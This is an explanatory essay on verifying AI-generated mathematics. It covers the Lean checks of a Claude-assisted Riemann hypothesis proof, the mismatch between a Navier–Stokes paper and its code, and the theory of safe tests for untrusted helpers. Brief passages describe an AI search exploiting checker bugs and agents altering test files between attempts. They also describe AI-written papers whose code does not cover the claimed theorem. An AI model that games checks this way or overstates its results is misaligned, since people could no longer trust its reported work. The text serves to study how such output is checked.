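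Dozens of people downloaded the code, compiled it without errors, and exported the bare proof to a file in the kernel's language. They all got the same file of 61,570,595,788 bytes. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* adds that an independent rebuild on a machine with no network connection matched it byte for byte. Everyone was therefore checking the same proof, and the result didn't depend on anything peculiar to Alpöge's computer.

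A library of this size might define its own "Riemann hypothesis" among its 175,187 files and prove that instead. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib. Two independent programs, comparator and con-leche, compared this statement with the theorem in Alpöge's code and found them identical.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log of the checks. It covers five main theorems, including the Riemann hypothesis and a generalisation of it to Dirichlet L-functions. Mathematicians use these relatives of the zeta function to study primes with a given remainder, such as those ending in 7. All five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the code doesn't assume the result it is supposed to prove. According to HeadTopics, Sutherland also tried using the theorem to derive other statements known to be equivalent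 to the Riemann hypothesis. Those derivations would probably have failed if the formal statement had been subtly wrong.

A later result shows why the list of axioms matters. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to a wider family of functions. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that the extension's code also compiles, but adds three axioms that stand for theorems from the published literature. Until someone confirms that each axiom matches its theorem, the proof is conditional on all three being true.

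The remaining worry was that Lean itself might accept a false proof. Its kernel has had a bug that made it possible to prove false statements, and a system that searches for anything the kernel will accept might find another, even if nobody intended it to. Several groups therefore ran the exported proof through other checkers, written independently and in different programming languages. Nanoda, which is written in Rust, accepted it in about 28 minutes, and con-leche in 3 minutes and 15 seconds. A third checker, lean4lean, checked the files one at a time. Five files exceeded its step limit but passed once Sutherland raised it.

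The Lean and Mathlib communities also list the official kernel among the checkers that accepted the export. In Sutherland's log, that kernel was still replaying the whole export on 22 November, though ENTER.CO reports that it had already accepted every file separately. The discrepancy matters little in practice, given the other checkers' results.

Unusually, con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, each have a formal proof, based on ordinary set theory, that they can't accept a proof of something false. This guarantee covers flaws in Lean's logic as well as programming errors. It holds regardless of who or what wrote the proof being checked, which is the kind of safety the theory requires against a hostile helper.

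The last precaution is against code hidden in the source files. Lean files can include programs that run during compilation, which is how extensions work. In principle, such a program could interfere with the checking, perhaps by registering a theorem without sending it to the kernel. The export contains only definitions and proofs, with no executable code, so anything hidden in Alpöge's files could not affect the checkers that read the export.

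A user still has to trust the one-line statement, the Mathlib definitions behind it, the consistency of set theory, and that several unrelated programs on different computers have not all made the same mistake. The user does not have to trust the 17 million lines. Xataka reports that Sutherland told *Scientific American* the probability of something being wrong was "approximately zero".

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, applies a different standard. On 22 November its website still listed the hypothesis as unsolved. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) explains that a solution must appear in a suitable publication, then stand for at least two years and win general acceptance among mathematicians. These rules assume that mathematicians gain confidence in a proof by studying it. In this case they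 gained nearly all their confidence before studying the proof, and most of that study is still to be done.

### What has the user gained?

People who only need to know that the Riemann hypothesis is true have gained a great deal. Mathematicians have written hundreds of theorems that assume it or its generalisation, and those that assume only what Alpöge's five theorems prove no longer depend on an unproven assumption. One of them concerns Gary Miller's 1976 fast test for prime numbers. Eric Bach later showed that, if the generalised hypothesis is true, the test needs at most 2(ln n)² simple trials for a number n. For a hundred-digit number, that is about 106,000 trials, which a computer can do quickly. Programmers can now rely on that bound without knowing anything about theta lifts.

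Many mathematicians think this misses the purpose of their subject. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine that mathematics is about the question "why?", which this proof "doesn't answer at all". Others objected to how Alpöge released it. Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal thought an intelligible account should have come before the announcement, and Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to publish a proof without fully understanding it. The Algorithmic Bridge collected these reactions and some warmer ones. James Maynard of Oxford said the proof could rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people understand it properly.

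The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) argues that AI companies are promoting a new set of values that puts technical validity above understanding, clarity and accountability. It adds that nobody can claim to understand the proof or take responsibility for it, and that no mathematician can confirm with full certainty that it is correct.

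The point about certainty is weak because human proofs were never held to full certainty either, as the referees of the Kepler proof found. Someone who reads a long paper to the end may still miss an error. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of which included some Lean code. By mid-November it had retracted three because of a sign error, and none of the three had any Lean code. For the narrow question of whether a statement is true, the machine check is better evidence than refereeing.

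The objection about responsibility is more serious, because a checker can't correct a misleading summary, explain which ideas are new or answer questions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that this proof at least has a human author whom others can consult. That helps somewhat, though Alpöge is still learning parts of the mathematics.

Tao has also tried to describe the knowledge that goes missing, which he calls the "penumbra" of a proof, according to Superinteressante. People who prove a theorem usually spend months on approaches that fail, and in the process they learn which steps are essential and which are routine. They pass some of this on in their papers, even when they don't state it outright. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* reports that Tao argued in an October lecture that pursuing solutions alone had become "actively harmful" to mathematics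 in the long run. On this view, open problems were valuable largely because people had to develop new ideas to solve them. A helper that delivers only the solution removes the reason to develop those ideas.

How much this matters depends on whether people can come to understand the proof later, and the early signs are encouraging. Five days after Alpöge's announcement, Luke Sernau of Anthropic, with colleagues and Claude, published a version of about 76,000 lines, 99.6% fewer than the original. They also wrote a more readable version of around 300,000 lines. The shortened proof keeps all five main theorems and has passed independent checks. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has set out the central argument in 15 steps. According to Root.cz, the proof constructs objects that must be divisible by very large numbers but can't be very large themselves. The tension between these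 requirements leads to the exponent 1/2. This begins to answer Radziwiłł's "why?". Similarly, Radziwiłł summarized an earlier AI proof in half a page.

Such shortening is much safer with a checker, because anyone can delete or replace a part and find out at once whether the proof still works. Peter Scholze, a leading number theorist, had doubts about one of his own theorems and in 2020 challenged Lean users to verify it. A team under Johan Commelin did so with only minor corrections, and according to a presentation from the Lean project (2026), they simplified the argument without fully understanding it. Scholze compared the proof to a thick jungle and Lean to an assistant that helps find a way through. The experts here understood more of the proof after the formal check than before.

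People may not come to understand every AI proof in this way. An exceptional number of capable people worked on the Riemann proof with Claude's help, and few of OpenAI's 722 papers will get similar attention. A proof that nobody has studied is therefore still useful to someone who only wants to use the theorem, but not to someone who wants help with the next problem.

### When the paper and the proof differ

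Companies often publish a paper alongside the Lean code that serves as the certificate, but the paper may not give the user a useful explanation. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a 166-page paper with its Lean code for the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The proof shows that the equations can break down in a finite time under a smooth outside force. NPR reported in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that mathematicians believed the result but had learned little from the text. Javier Gómez-Serrano, who had worked on the AlphaEvolve study, said the paper was "not written for humans".

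In October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compared parts of the paper with the Lean code and found that the two did not match (*Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, 2026). They begin with a school-level example of how this can happen, in which the task is to show that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a faulty proof, which factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1), and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorisation. Lean correctly accepted that proof, but the argument the chatbot had been asked to translate was still wrong.

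The first mismatch in the Navier–Stokes proof concerns a lemma that bounds a function and its first m derivatives using the derivatives of another function, F. According to the paper, the first m + 4 derivatives of F are enough. The corresponding Lean theorem is weaker because it needs m + 5. Both arguments add up infinitely many terms, one for each pair of whole numbers. The paper uses terms that shrink like the inverse cube of the numbers' size, but the Lean proof reuses a general result with inverse fourth powers, which requires the extra derivative.

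The second concerns an estimate of the effect of pressure near the edge of a large region. The paper's bound depends on one measure of how large the velocities are. The Lean bound also depends on how sharply they vary from point to point, and there is no evident way to derive the paper's bound from the Lean one. The proofs differ here too. The paper cites an earlier work for a general fact about certain transformations, while the Lean proof uses a simpler special case and needs extra steps elsewhere to compensate.

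Bastounis and colleagues trace such differences to the loop that produces the Lean code. The model revises its proof until Lean accepts it, using the written argument only as a guide. Nothing in the loop rewards the model for staying close to that argument, and if the argument contains an error, the model can succeed only by departing from it.

The team that found the mismatch between OpenAI's paper and its Lean proof doesn't claim that the paper is wrong. The mismatch doesn't cast doubt on the main theorem either, because the Lean proof reaches it with the weaker lemmas. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that the discrepancy took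 the team two weeks of detailed checking to find and that OpenAI has confirmed it.

The finding does mean that Lean certified only the paper's final result. Mathematicians rarely read a long paper for that alone. Someone working on a different fluid problem may want to borrow the lemma about derivatives, but the version with m + 4 has no more support than any other claim in an unrefereed manuscript.

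Sometimes even the main result lacks a certificate. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mastodon, quotes Buzzard's count for OpenAI's October papers. Of 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an open problem in algebra since 1960, but the principal theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. Buzzard adds that OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorem. It published some code with each paper, and readers could easily assume that the code covered more than it did.

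Translating the Lean proof back into English wouldn't solve the problem, because someone would then have to check the translation. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can do such checks for every possible text. They show that resolving all the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will ever stop, which no program can solve for every case. People can still compare a particular paper with its code, as this team did, but the comparison is slow and has to be done again for each paper.

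The same caution applies to the prose accounts of the Riemann proof that appeared within days of its release. One runs to 1,687 pages and another, by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, to 1,155. AI did much of the writing, and no independent person has reviewed either in full, according to Root.cz. Both help readers connect the argument to the verified code, which makes errors easier to find. But a reader who wants to rely on a lemma still has to find it in the Lean code and compare the two statements.

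## Do these systems meet the conditions of the theory?

A proof checker lets people rely on a theorem even if they can't follow how the model proved it. Similarly, a universal user in the theory of goal-oriented communication can work with any helper in a class without knowing which one it is working with. The papers on the theory appeared between 2007 and 2013, before FunSearch, AlphaCode or AlphaProof, so matching its conditions to these systems takes some interpretation. The theory's theorems apply only to systems that meet their assumptions.

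The theory does not seem to have a well-known application to language models. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026) addresses a related question by treating the user and the language-model system as players in a "cheap talk" game, in which sending a message does not itself affect either player's payoff. It analyses the game's equilibria, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, and how much information about the task reaches the model. Goal-oriented communication focuses more on how the user can recognise success.

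| Condition | Program search | Code filtered by tests | Machine-checked proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referee (what counts as success) | The object or program does what the user wants | The program is right on every allowed input | The statement the user has in mind is true |
| Sensing (what the user can test) | The evaluator's score | Results on a finite set of inputs | The kernel's verdict on a formal statement |
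| Is the test safe? | Yes for an exact property, no for an average over samples | No | Yes, if the formal statement is right and the checker is sound |
| Is the test viable? | Yes, if a good program can run within the time limit | Yes, if the expected outputs are right | Only if the model can write the proof formally |
| What changes between attempts? | The outputs and the examples in the prompt | Mostly the outputs | The outputs, often with error messages added to the prompt |
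| Is the language unknown? | No | No | No |
| Is the helper known to be helpful? | Not on open problems | Usually, on contest problems | Not on open problems |
| Does the goal forgive errors? | During the search only | During the search, and up to the submission limit in a contest | During the search only |
| Can the user reset the helper? | Yes | Yes for fresh samples, not for agents that keep memory | Yes for fresh samples, not for agents that keep memory |

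### Safe and viable tests

In 2008 Juba and Sudan described examples closely related to two of these systems. In one, a user is looking for an object with a property that a computer can check quickly. The user can inspect any location by naming it, and asks a helper where to look. The test passes once the user inspects a location whose contents have the property. Juba and Sudan show that a universal user can find such an object efficiently with any helper that would make the search efficient for some user. In program search, a location corresponds to the text of a program, and inspecting it means running the program. If the property is "a cap set in dimension 8 with more than 496 points", the test and the referee apply the same criterion, so the test is safe whatever the model suggests.

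The other example is a user who wants an interesting theorem with a proof and lets the helper choose the theorem. A proof checker alone would accept a trivial theorem such as "3 is odd". Juba and Sudan therefore have the user run its own proof-finding program for a limited time, and accept the theorem only if that program fails to prove it and the helper then supplies a valid proof. Lean checks only the proof, so people still have to judge whether the theorem is interesting.

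A finite set of tests isn't safe, for the same reason that no user could manage the two printers without feedback. If a right program and a wrong one give the same results on every test, the user can't tell which is right, however many samples the system draws.

A low rate of false accepts doesn't make a test suite safe either. For a one-shot goal, safety requires the chance of a false success to be negligible with every helper in the class. If 1% of one model's wrong programs pass, that rate describes only the mistakes that model tends to make. Another model's mistakes may be harder to catch, and Iyengar found that wrong programs from stronger models pass more often.

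The kernel of a proof assistant comes much closer, since its verdict on a fixed statement doesn't depend on who wrote the proof. But the statement may differ from what the user had in mind. Juba and Sudan call what the user wants a "meta-goal", which may involve things the user can't observe. A "syntactic goal" is a condition the user can compute from its own side of the exchange. It is acceptable only if meeting it also achieves the meta-goal, except with negligible probability. Experts had agreed on a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in advance, so there is little doubt that a proof of that statement would give the user what they wanted. There is no such agreement about what makes a good image decoder.

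A safe test can also exclude helpers that could have fulfilled the user's wish. Juba and Sudan mention a user who wants new theorems and demands proofs, which the helper may be unable or unwilling to give. They call a syntactic goal well designed if every helper that could fulfil the wish can also pass the test with some user. Lean did not meet this condition for the four-dimensional Kakeya proof, which AlphaProof couldn't formalise. Anyone who accepted only Lean proofs would have had to reject the result, which people then confirmed by hand.

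### One strategy or many?

A universal user goes through a list of its own strategies. It retries them, but it also moves on to others, because a strategy may never work with a particular helper, however many times it is retried. AlphaCode drew up to a million programs for a problem under one rule, which in the theory's terms means it kept retrying a single randomised strategy.

The program search system FunSearch is also a single strategy with a long memory, rather than a list of strategies, because the rule for building prompts stays the same throughout a run even though the prompts change as new programs enter the database. People switch strategies between runs, as when the researchers gave AlphaEvolve a hint about Nikodym sets or changed FunSearch's skeleton to look only for symmetric admissible sets.

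The closest match to a universal user is therefore a research team together with its software. The match is loose because the theorem's user has a program that will eventually list a strategy that works. A research team has no such program and may run out of strategies to try before it finds one that works.

Program search also gets more information from each attempt than the theory's yes-or-no test provides. Juba suggested that real systems could often give richer feedback, such as "off by x" instead of "wrong". A score gives this kind of feedback, and an error message from Lean does too, though less precisely.

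### A language both sides know

Language models already write English, Python and Lean, so the lack of a shared language, the problem that led to the theory, has mostly disappeared here. Goldreich and colleagues advise a user who has a good guess about the helper's language to put the matching strategy first on the list. The user then loses nothing if the guess is right, and can fall back on the remaining strategies if it is wrong. With a language model, a plain request in English is nearly always a good first strategy to try.

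Juba and Sudan still saw a use for shared languages despite their results. They suggested that a shared language makes communication efficient over the long term, though they weren't sure whether it mainly reduces the number of messages or the number of bits sent. Juba also describes a result for helpers designed with a certain population of users in mind. A newcomer who picks strategies at random from a similar population does roughly as well as its typical member. Something like this may explain why copying other people's prompts is a reasonable way to start with a new model, though this is an analogy, not an application of the result.

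Sharing a language doesn't prevent every misunderstanding. Juba's example is the Mars Climate Orbiter, a spacecraft that failed because two teams' programs exchanged valid numbers, but one used imperial units and the other expected metric ones. Similarly, a model may write a function that returns an angle in degrees when the user wanted radians. Testing the function with any known angle except zero will expose the mistake, so the user doesn't have to investigate how the model interpreted the request.

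### When nobody knows whether the helper can help

The existence theorem assumes that some strategy on the list works with the helper. This is reasonable for contest problems, since people have written correct solutions and models have solved many similar tasks. For an open problem, nobody knows whether the assumption holds. If dimension 8 has no cap set of 513 points, the verifier will reject every candidate and the search will never end. A long run of failures wouldn't show the user that no such set exists, because the next sample might still succeed.

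Juba and Sudan's user for PSPACE problems could avoid waiting forever by running an exhaustive computation alongside the conversation. That doesn't help here, because there are around 3¹⁶⁰⁰ possibilities. AlphaProof reduced the risk of waiting forever by trying to disprove statements as well as prove them. The search can still fail if a statement has neither a proof nor a disproof, or has only proofs that are far too hard to find.

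If the helper is useless, a user with a safe test wastes computing time but doesn't accept a wrong answer. The user also doesn't need to know the helper's goals. Goldreich and colleagues extend the theory to helpers that have goals of their own, such as getting paid. The guarantee for the user stays the same, provided that some user strategy would succeed with that helper.

### Which errors count?

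The theory's endless goals allow any finite number of failures. A generate-and-verify system can tolerate just as many during its search, because a rejected candidate has no effect outside the system. Once someone accepts a result and acts on it, the goal becomes one-shot, and a wrong result counts as a failure.

Programming contests lie somewhere in between. AlphaCode could submit ten programs for each problem and solved it if any of them passed. This resembles the theory's forgiving goals, which a user can reach without feedback by sending every possible answer. The limit of ten made some selection necessary, but AlphaCode did not have to identify which of the ten programs was correct, as a programmer who must install one of them would.

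A company that uses a model every day has something like an endless goal, but a fixed prompt and a fixed checker are poorly suited to it. If one accepted answer in a thousand is wrong and the rate never falls, the errors add up without limit and the goal fails. The company could choose a less demanding goal. Goldreich and colleagues leave that choice to the user, and mention a user who is content if mistakes occur only with a small constant probability. The company would then only need to detect when the error rate rises too high, which it could do by carefully checking a random sample of accepted answers.

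### Helpers that the user can reset

Goldreich and colleagues call a helper resettable if a special message from the user returns it to its initial state. After a reset, earlier wrong attempts no longer affect the helper. For example, resetting a printer with half a garbled job in its memory makes it usable again. Their main results on resetting also require every helper in the class to respond to the same reset message, so that the user doesn't have to discover it.

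Opening a new conversation with a language model usually works as a message that returns it to its initial state, because the model no longer has the old text and its parameters have not changed. Each sample in AlphaCode or FunSearch therefore came from a helper in its initial state. FunSearch kept a database of earlier programs, but the database belongs to the user's side, along with the prompts and the evaluator.

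Resetting a helper lets the user check its answers against one another. Suppose it claims that 37 × 24 = 898. The user resets it and asks for 37 × 11, then resets it again and asks for 37 × 13. These two answers should add up to its first answer. A helper that remembered the first answer could choose two numbers that add up to 898, but a reset helper has no record of the total it needs to match. This check alone would miss errors that are consistent with one another, such as multiplying by 38 every time instead of 37.

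A program checker is a complete test of this kind. It judges a program's answer to one question partly by asking the program other questions, and it has only a small probability of accepting a wrong answer from a program without memory. Goldreich and colleagues prove that if a yes-or-no problem has a program checker, a universal user can solve it with any helper from a suitable class of resettable helpers. Each helper must be able to help some efficient user with a limited number of errors, and a program must be able to list the class and those limits.

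This guarantee probably lets a user safely hand over a wider range of problems to a helper whose memory can be erased than to one that remembers. For helpers that remember, Juba and Sudan's limit was PSPACE. Program checkers also exist for the hardest problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, which most computer scientists believe lie outside PSPACE.

One step of the proof doesn't carry over to language models. In that step, the user resets the helper, asks the same question many times and takes the majority answer, with more repetitions for later questions. However many questions the user asks, the expected number of wrong majority answers is then at most one. This bound depends on a known limit to the helper's errors, but a language model can repeat the same mistake in most of its samples. In Iyengar's data, the majority answer was often wrong even when some of the samples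 were right.

Resets also make practice runs informative, because a helper that is reset before every job behaves in practice as it would in a real job of the same kind. In another result, Goldreich and colleagues let the user try each strategy on small practice jobs alongside the real ones. A bad strategy must fail on jobs of some particular size, so the user can discover its weakness on small jobs before it fails on many large ones. The number of errors then has a limit that doesn't grow with the size of the real jobs, and practice takes at most a constant fraction of the total time. People do something similar when they try a prompt on a few small tasks first, but they have no comparable guarantee, since a prompt that works on small tasks may fail on large ones.

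Agents that keep memory lose much of this benefit, because they may save notes or change files that remain after the conversation ends. If an agent edits a test file during a failed attempt, the next attempt starts with an empty conversation but uses the altered tests. To reset everything, the user would also have to restore the files, and the theory treats these as partly belonging to the world. Goldreich and colleagues consider the user easiest to reset, then the helper, then the world. Programmers can often restore a folder from a copy, but they can't take back an email that an agent has sent.

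### Does every search with a checker fit the theory?

A sceptic could object that this comparison only gives familiar things new names. Every search with a checker has one part that proposes candidates and another that tests them, and anyone can call these a helper and a sensing function. Goldreich and colleagues propose, as a thesis, that their model can express every goal of communication. If the model fits everything, we learn little from finding that it fits FunSearch.

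The objection is fair about the method, as Goldreich and colleagues concede. They reply that treating sensing as a separate concept makes several tools available for the rest of the problem, and a list is only one of them. But the theory also sets conditions, and these systems don't all meet them. Test suites aren't safe, agents with memory aren't resettable, and none of the systems has the theorem's list of strategies. With these conditions, the theory can distinguish a cap set, which the user can accept from any source, from a program that has passed its tests.

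The theorems apply more strictly to a wide class of unknown helpers than to one familiar model. For a one-shot goal, a user that works with every helper in a class must contain a test that is safe for that class. Juba adds that designers can split such a user into a sensing function and a separate search without losing generality. Software that reliably got right answers from any model that could be of use would therefore have to contain a safe test. People may still trust a single model they know well on tasks where it has rarely been wrong, just as they trust a pocket calculator. But that trust depends on evidence about one model, and they would need new evidence to trust the next.

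The PSPACE limit is less directly useful because it concerns problems of unlimited size and a very wide class of helpers, whereas people use a few known models on problems of a fixed size. The reason for the limit is still relevant, though. The limit comes from what the user can check, not from the helper's power, and similarly, replacing a model with a much stronger one doesn't make a weak test suite safe.

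The theorem that a test must withstand hostile helpers also assumes a rich class of helpers, and people may have good reason to think that a familiar model is unlike the misleading helper in the proof. Juba and Sudan note that such shared background can make otherwise impossible goals achievable. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a checker for one known model must withstand a deliberate attack.

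Even if the model never tries to deceive anyone, there is reason to build the checker as if it did. A system that draws a million candidates and keeps whatever passes will find wrong answers that the checker accepts, along with right ones.

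## How many attempts are needed, and what does training save?

A safe test lets a user keep searching without accepting a wrong answer, but the search may take far too long. The universal user in the existence theorem tries the strategies on its list in order, and each wrong strategy causes some errors before the user drops it.

Goldreich and colleagues bound these errors for sensing functions that settle down, or detect trouble, within a known number of rounds, b. A wrong strategy can cause at most 4b errors, during its grace period and then briefly until the sensing function detects trouble. The right strategy adds at most 2b. If strategy number i suits the helper and b is the same for all strategies, the total is at most 4b(i − 1) + 2b. With b = 10 and i = 1,000, that is at most 39,980 errors.

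The total number of errors grows only in proportion to i, but i can be enormous. Suppose the list contains all programs in order of length. There are 2^ℓ programs of ℓ bits, so a strategy that takes ℓ bits to write down comes at position 2^ℓ or later, and each extra bit doubles the errors. A 100-byte strategy would come after more than 10²⁴⁰ others.

### Guessing a password

In general, no search method can avoid needing this many attempts. We can lock any helpful helper with an ℓ-bit password x, so that it responds as before to messages that begin with x and otherwise stays silent. The locked helper is still helpful, because a user who puts x in front of every message gets the same service with the same number of errors.

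Goldreich and colleagues prove that for every user and every ℓ, there is an ℓ-bit password with which the user's expected number of errors is at least 2^((ℓ−3)/2). If every round without help counts as a failure, the bound rises to 2^(ℓ−2). The theorem applies to goals that need a helper, in the sense that for every user there is a possible world in which a silent helper never leads to even a provisional success. The proof starts with the case where every round gets a verdict:

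1. Choose the password at random. Until the user sends a message that begins with it, the locked helper behaves exactly like a silent one. The user learns nothing except that its earlier guesses were wrong.
2. Each message begins with only one ℓ-bit string, so m rounds test at most m passwords. The chance of finding the right one in that time is at most m/2^ℓ.
3. Set m = 2^(ℓ−1). With probability at least 1/2, the user has not found the password after m rounds, and every one of those rounds was a failure. The expected number of errors is therefore at least ½ × 2^(ℓ−1) = 2^(ℓ−2).
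4. This is an average over all passwords, so at least one password causes that many errors.

The weaker bound allows for rounds in which it is too early to tell. A wait without a verdict counts as an error only if it exceeds a set limit, so the guaranteed number of errors in m rounds without success is only √m. Half the square root of 2^(ℓ−1) is 2^((ℓ−3)/2).

For a 40-bit password, the two bounds are about 370,000 and about 275 billion errors. Forty bits is five characters of ordinary text, and a user who knows them avoids all of these errors. Unlimited computing power would not help a user who doesn't know them, because what that user lacks is information.

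### Expectations that fit

In *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs*, Juba and Sudan ask why a designer would put a password on a helper. A designer who wants to keep strangers out wants the search to be long. But some passwords are strings that the designer expects everyone to know. PostScript printers, for instance, expect files to begin with "%!PS-Adobe". A blind search would never find this 80-bit string, but anyone who has seen a PostScript file would try it early.

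Juba and Sudan describe such expectations with two probability distributions over user strategies. Q describes the strategies the helper's designer means to serve, and P describes those the user thinks a typical helper would serve. The agreement α between them is the sum, over all strategies, of the smaller of the two probabilities. For example, if the user gives three languages probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and the designer gives them 10%, 20% and 70%, then α = 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4.

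The theorem concerns PSPACE-complete problems, where the user can test answers with an interactive proof. For each such problem there are polynomials q and r such that, for every P that a computer can sample efficiently, some user solves questions of length n in expected time at most q(n, 1/α) × t(r(n)). Here t is the average time that a user drawn from Q needs with the helper. The user in the theorem draws strategies at random from P instead of going through a list. It is fast if the agreement α isn't tiny and the helper serves its intended users quickly.

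A user with two theories of what the helper expects can draw from each half the time, which slows it down by only a constant factor. This does not make a random 40-bit password any easier to guess, because a user with no information about the password can achieve an agreement of at most 2⁻⁴⁰.

Juba and Vempala prove in *Semantic Communication for Simple Goals is Equivalent to On-line Learning* that some shared expectation is also necessary. Suppose that for every distribution over strategies, there is a helper with which a strategy drawn from that distribution escapes a bad state in the time allowed with probability at most ε. Then for any fixed schedule of strategies, there is a helper with which the user needs at least 1/(ε(1 + 1/δ)) tries to escape with probability δ. For an even chance of escape, that is at least 1/(3ε) tries.

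### Learning from each mistake

Trying strategies one by one from a list is slow because each alarm rules out only one. Juba and Vempala study simple goals where one mistake can rule out many strategies. Each round is a separate task, and a strategy is a fixed function from the message the user receives to the message it sends. The user gets the test result for each round by the next one. The test may miss a single error, but after the first round it raises no alarms against a suitable function.

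They prove that reaching such goals is equivalent to online learning, in which a learner answers a series of questions and is told after each answer only whether it was right. An online learner that makes at most m mistakes, and changes its hypothesis only after a mistake, is a universal user that makes at most m + 1 errors, because the test may miss one error. Conversely, a universal user that makes at most m errors on every goal of this kind is an online learner that makes at most m mistakes.

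The saving can be large. Suppose the user sends only a 0 or a 1, and there are 2⁴⁰ candidate functions. In each round the user sends the answer that most of the remaining functions would give. If an alarm follows, all the functions in that majority were wrong, and the user discards them. Each mistake removes at least half of the candidates, so 40 mistakes leave at most one, and the user makes at most 41 mistakes in total.

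Keeping track of a trillion functions takes a lot of computing, but some classes of functions can be learned without tracking each one. A linear threshold rule multiplies n inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and sends 1 if the total reaches a threshold. With whole-number weights of about b bits, there are roughly 2^((b+2)(n+1)) such rules. Juba and Vempala give an efficient learner whose number of mistakes grows only in proportion to n²(b + log n).

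This is consistent with the password theorem, because a password comes from a very large set of possible messages and a wrong guess rules out only itself. Juba and Vempala prove a similar limit for their simple goals. If the right reply could be any member of a set Y, and the user learns only whether each reply was right, for every user there is a helper that causes at least |Y|/2 errors in the worst case. Programs and proofs also come from very large sets, so this kind of learning barely shortens the search for them.

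### From random typing to a language model

If a model gives a right answer with probability p on each independent attempt, the user needs 1/p attempts on average. This is because the first attempt fails with probability 1 − p and leaves the user back at the start, so the expected number of attempts, E, satisfies E = 1 + (1 − p)E. The chance of at least one right answer in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If p is one in a thousand, the user needs 1,000 attempts on average, and the chance of at least one right answer is 63% in 1,000 attempts and 95% in 3,000. These figures assume a checker that makes no mistakes. With an imperfect checker, more attempts also lead to more false accepts.

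Someone typing at random from the 95 printable characters would produce a particular 200-character program about once in 10³⁹⁶ attempts. Many different programs may solve the same problem, but far too few to make up for these odds. A model trained on human text and code puts most of its probability on text that people might have written, which includes working programs. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) reports that even Gemma-2B, a small model from 2024, was right about once in 5,000 samples across a set of contest problems. Training therefore plays much the same role as compatible expectations do in the theory, although the theorem concerns strategies for using a helper, not a model's answers.

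*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves a more direct result. It compares a model with a reference source of good answers, and measures the share of the source's answers that the model is at least N times less likely to produce than the source is. If the user draws on the order of N samples and keeps the best, the result falls short of the source by roughly that share. Training a model to predict text tends to reduce the share, but in an experiment on graph problems, the model's coverage of good answers sometimes got worse while its predictions kept improving on average.

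### How success grows with the number of samples

In such experiments, coverage is the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct. Brown and colleagues measured it with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. Gemma-2B's coverage of the contest problems in CodeContests rose from 0.02% with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. At the prices of the time, five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the faults for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per fault with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

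Coverage in these experiments rose slowly and steadily as the number of samples grew by several orders of magnitude, although the formula predicts a fast rise for any single problem. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain the difference by the spread of p across problems. For example, if three problems have p equal to one in ten, one in a thousand and one in a hundred thousand, average coverage is 3% with one sample, 37% with a hundred, 70% with ten thousand and almost 100% with a million. Each hundredfold increase in samples solves about one more problem. Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern on 128 mathematics problems. The failure rate fell exponentially on each problem, but a few problems with tiny p slowed the rise in average coverage.

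The average of p is therefore a poor guide to how many attempts a search needs. In the example, the average is about 3.4%, which suggests 30 attempts, but the hardest problem needs 100,000.

On some problems, coverage stays at zero. None of the eight Pythia models that Brown and colleagues tested solved a single CodeContests problem in 10,000 samples each, perhaps because their training included less code. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) drew 1,024 samples per problem from a newer model, Qwen3-14B-Base, and got no right answer on 139 of 377 CodeContests problems. If all 1,024 samples fail on a problem, we can say with 95% confidence only that p, the chance that a single sample is right, is below about 0.29%. If p were one in a thousand, all 1,024 samples would still fail 36% of the time.

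### Training against the checker

Developers can also use the checker's verdicts for reinforcement learning, which makes successful answers more likely. Cheng and colleagues trained the Qwen model this way on mathematics and code. The table gives coverage before and after training, in per cent.

| Problems | Model | 1 sample | 16 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | Before | 19.7 | 42.7 | 57.9 | 63.1 |
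| CodeContests | After | 31.6 | 48.4 | 56.1 | 60.5 |
| AIME 2025 (school mathematics contest) | Before | 12.0 | 33.2 | 62.3 | 76.7 |
| AIME 2025 (school mathematics contest) | After | 31.2 | 58.4 | 79.1 | 90.0 |
| BoxNet (a reasoning task) | Before | 3.8 | 17.9 | 30.1 | 34.0 |
| BoxNet (a reasoning task) | After | 11.2 | 30.3 | 47.6 | 67.0 |

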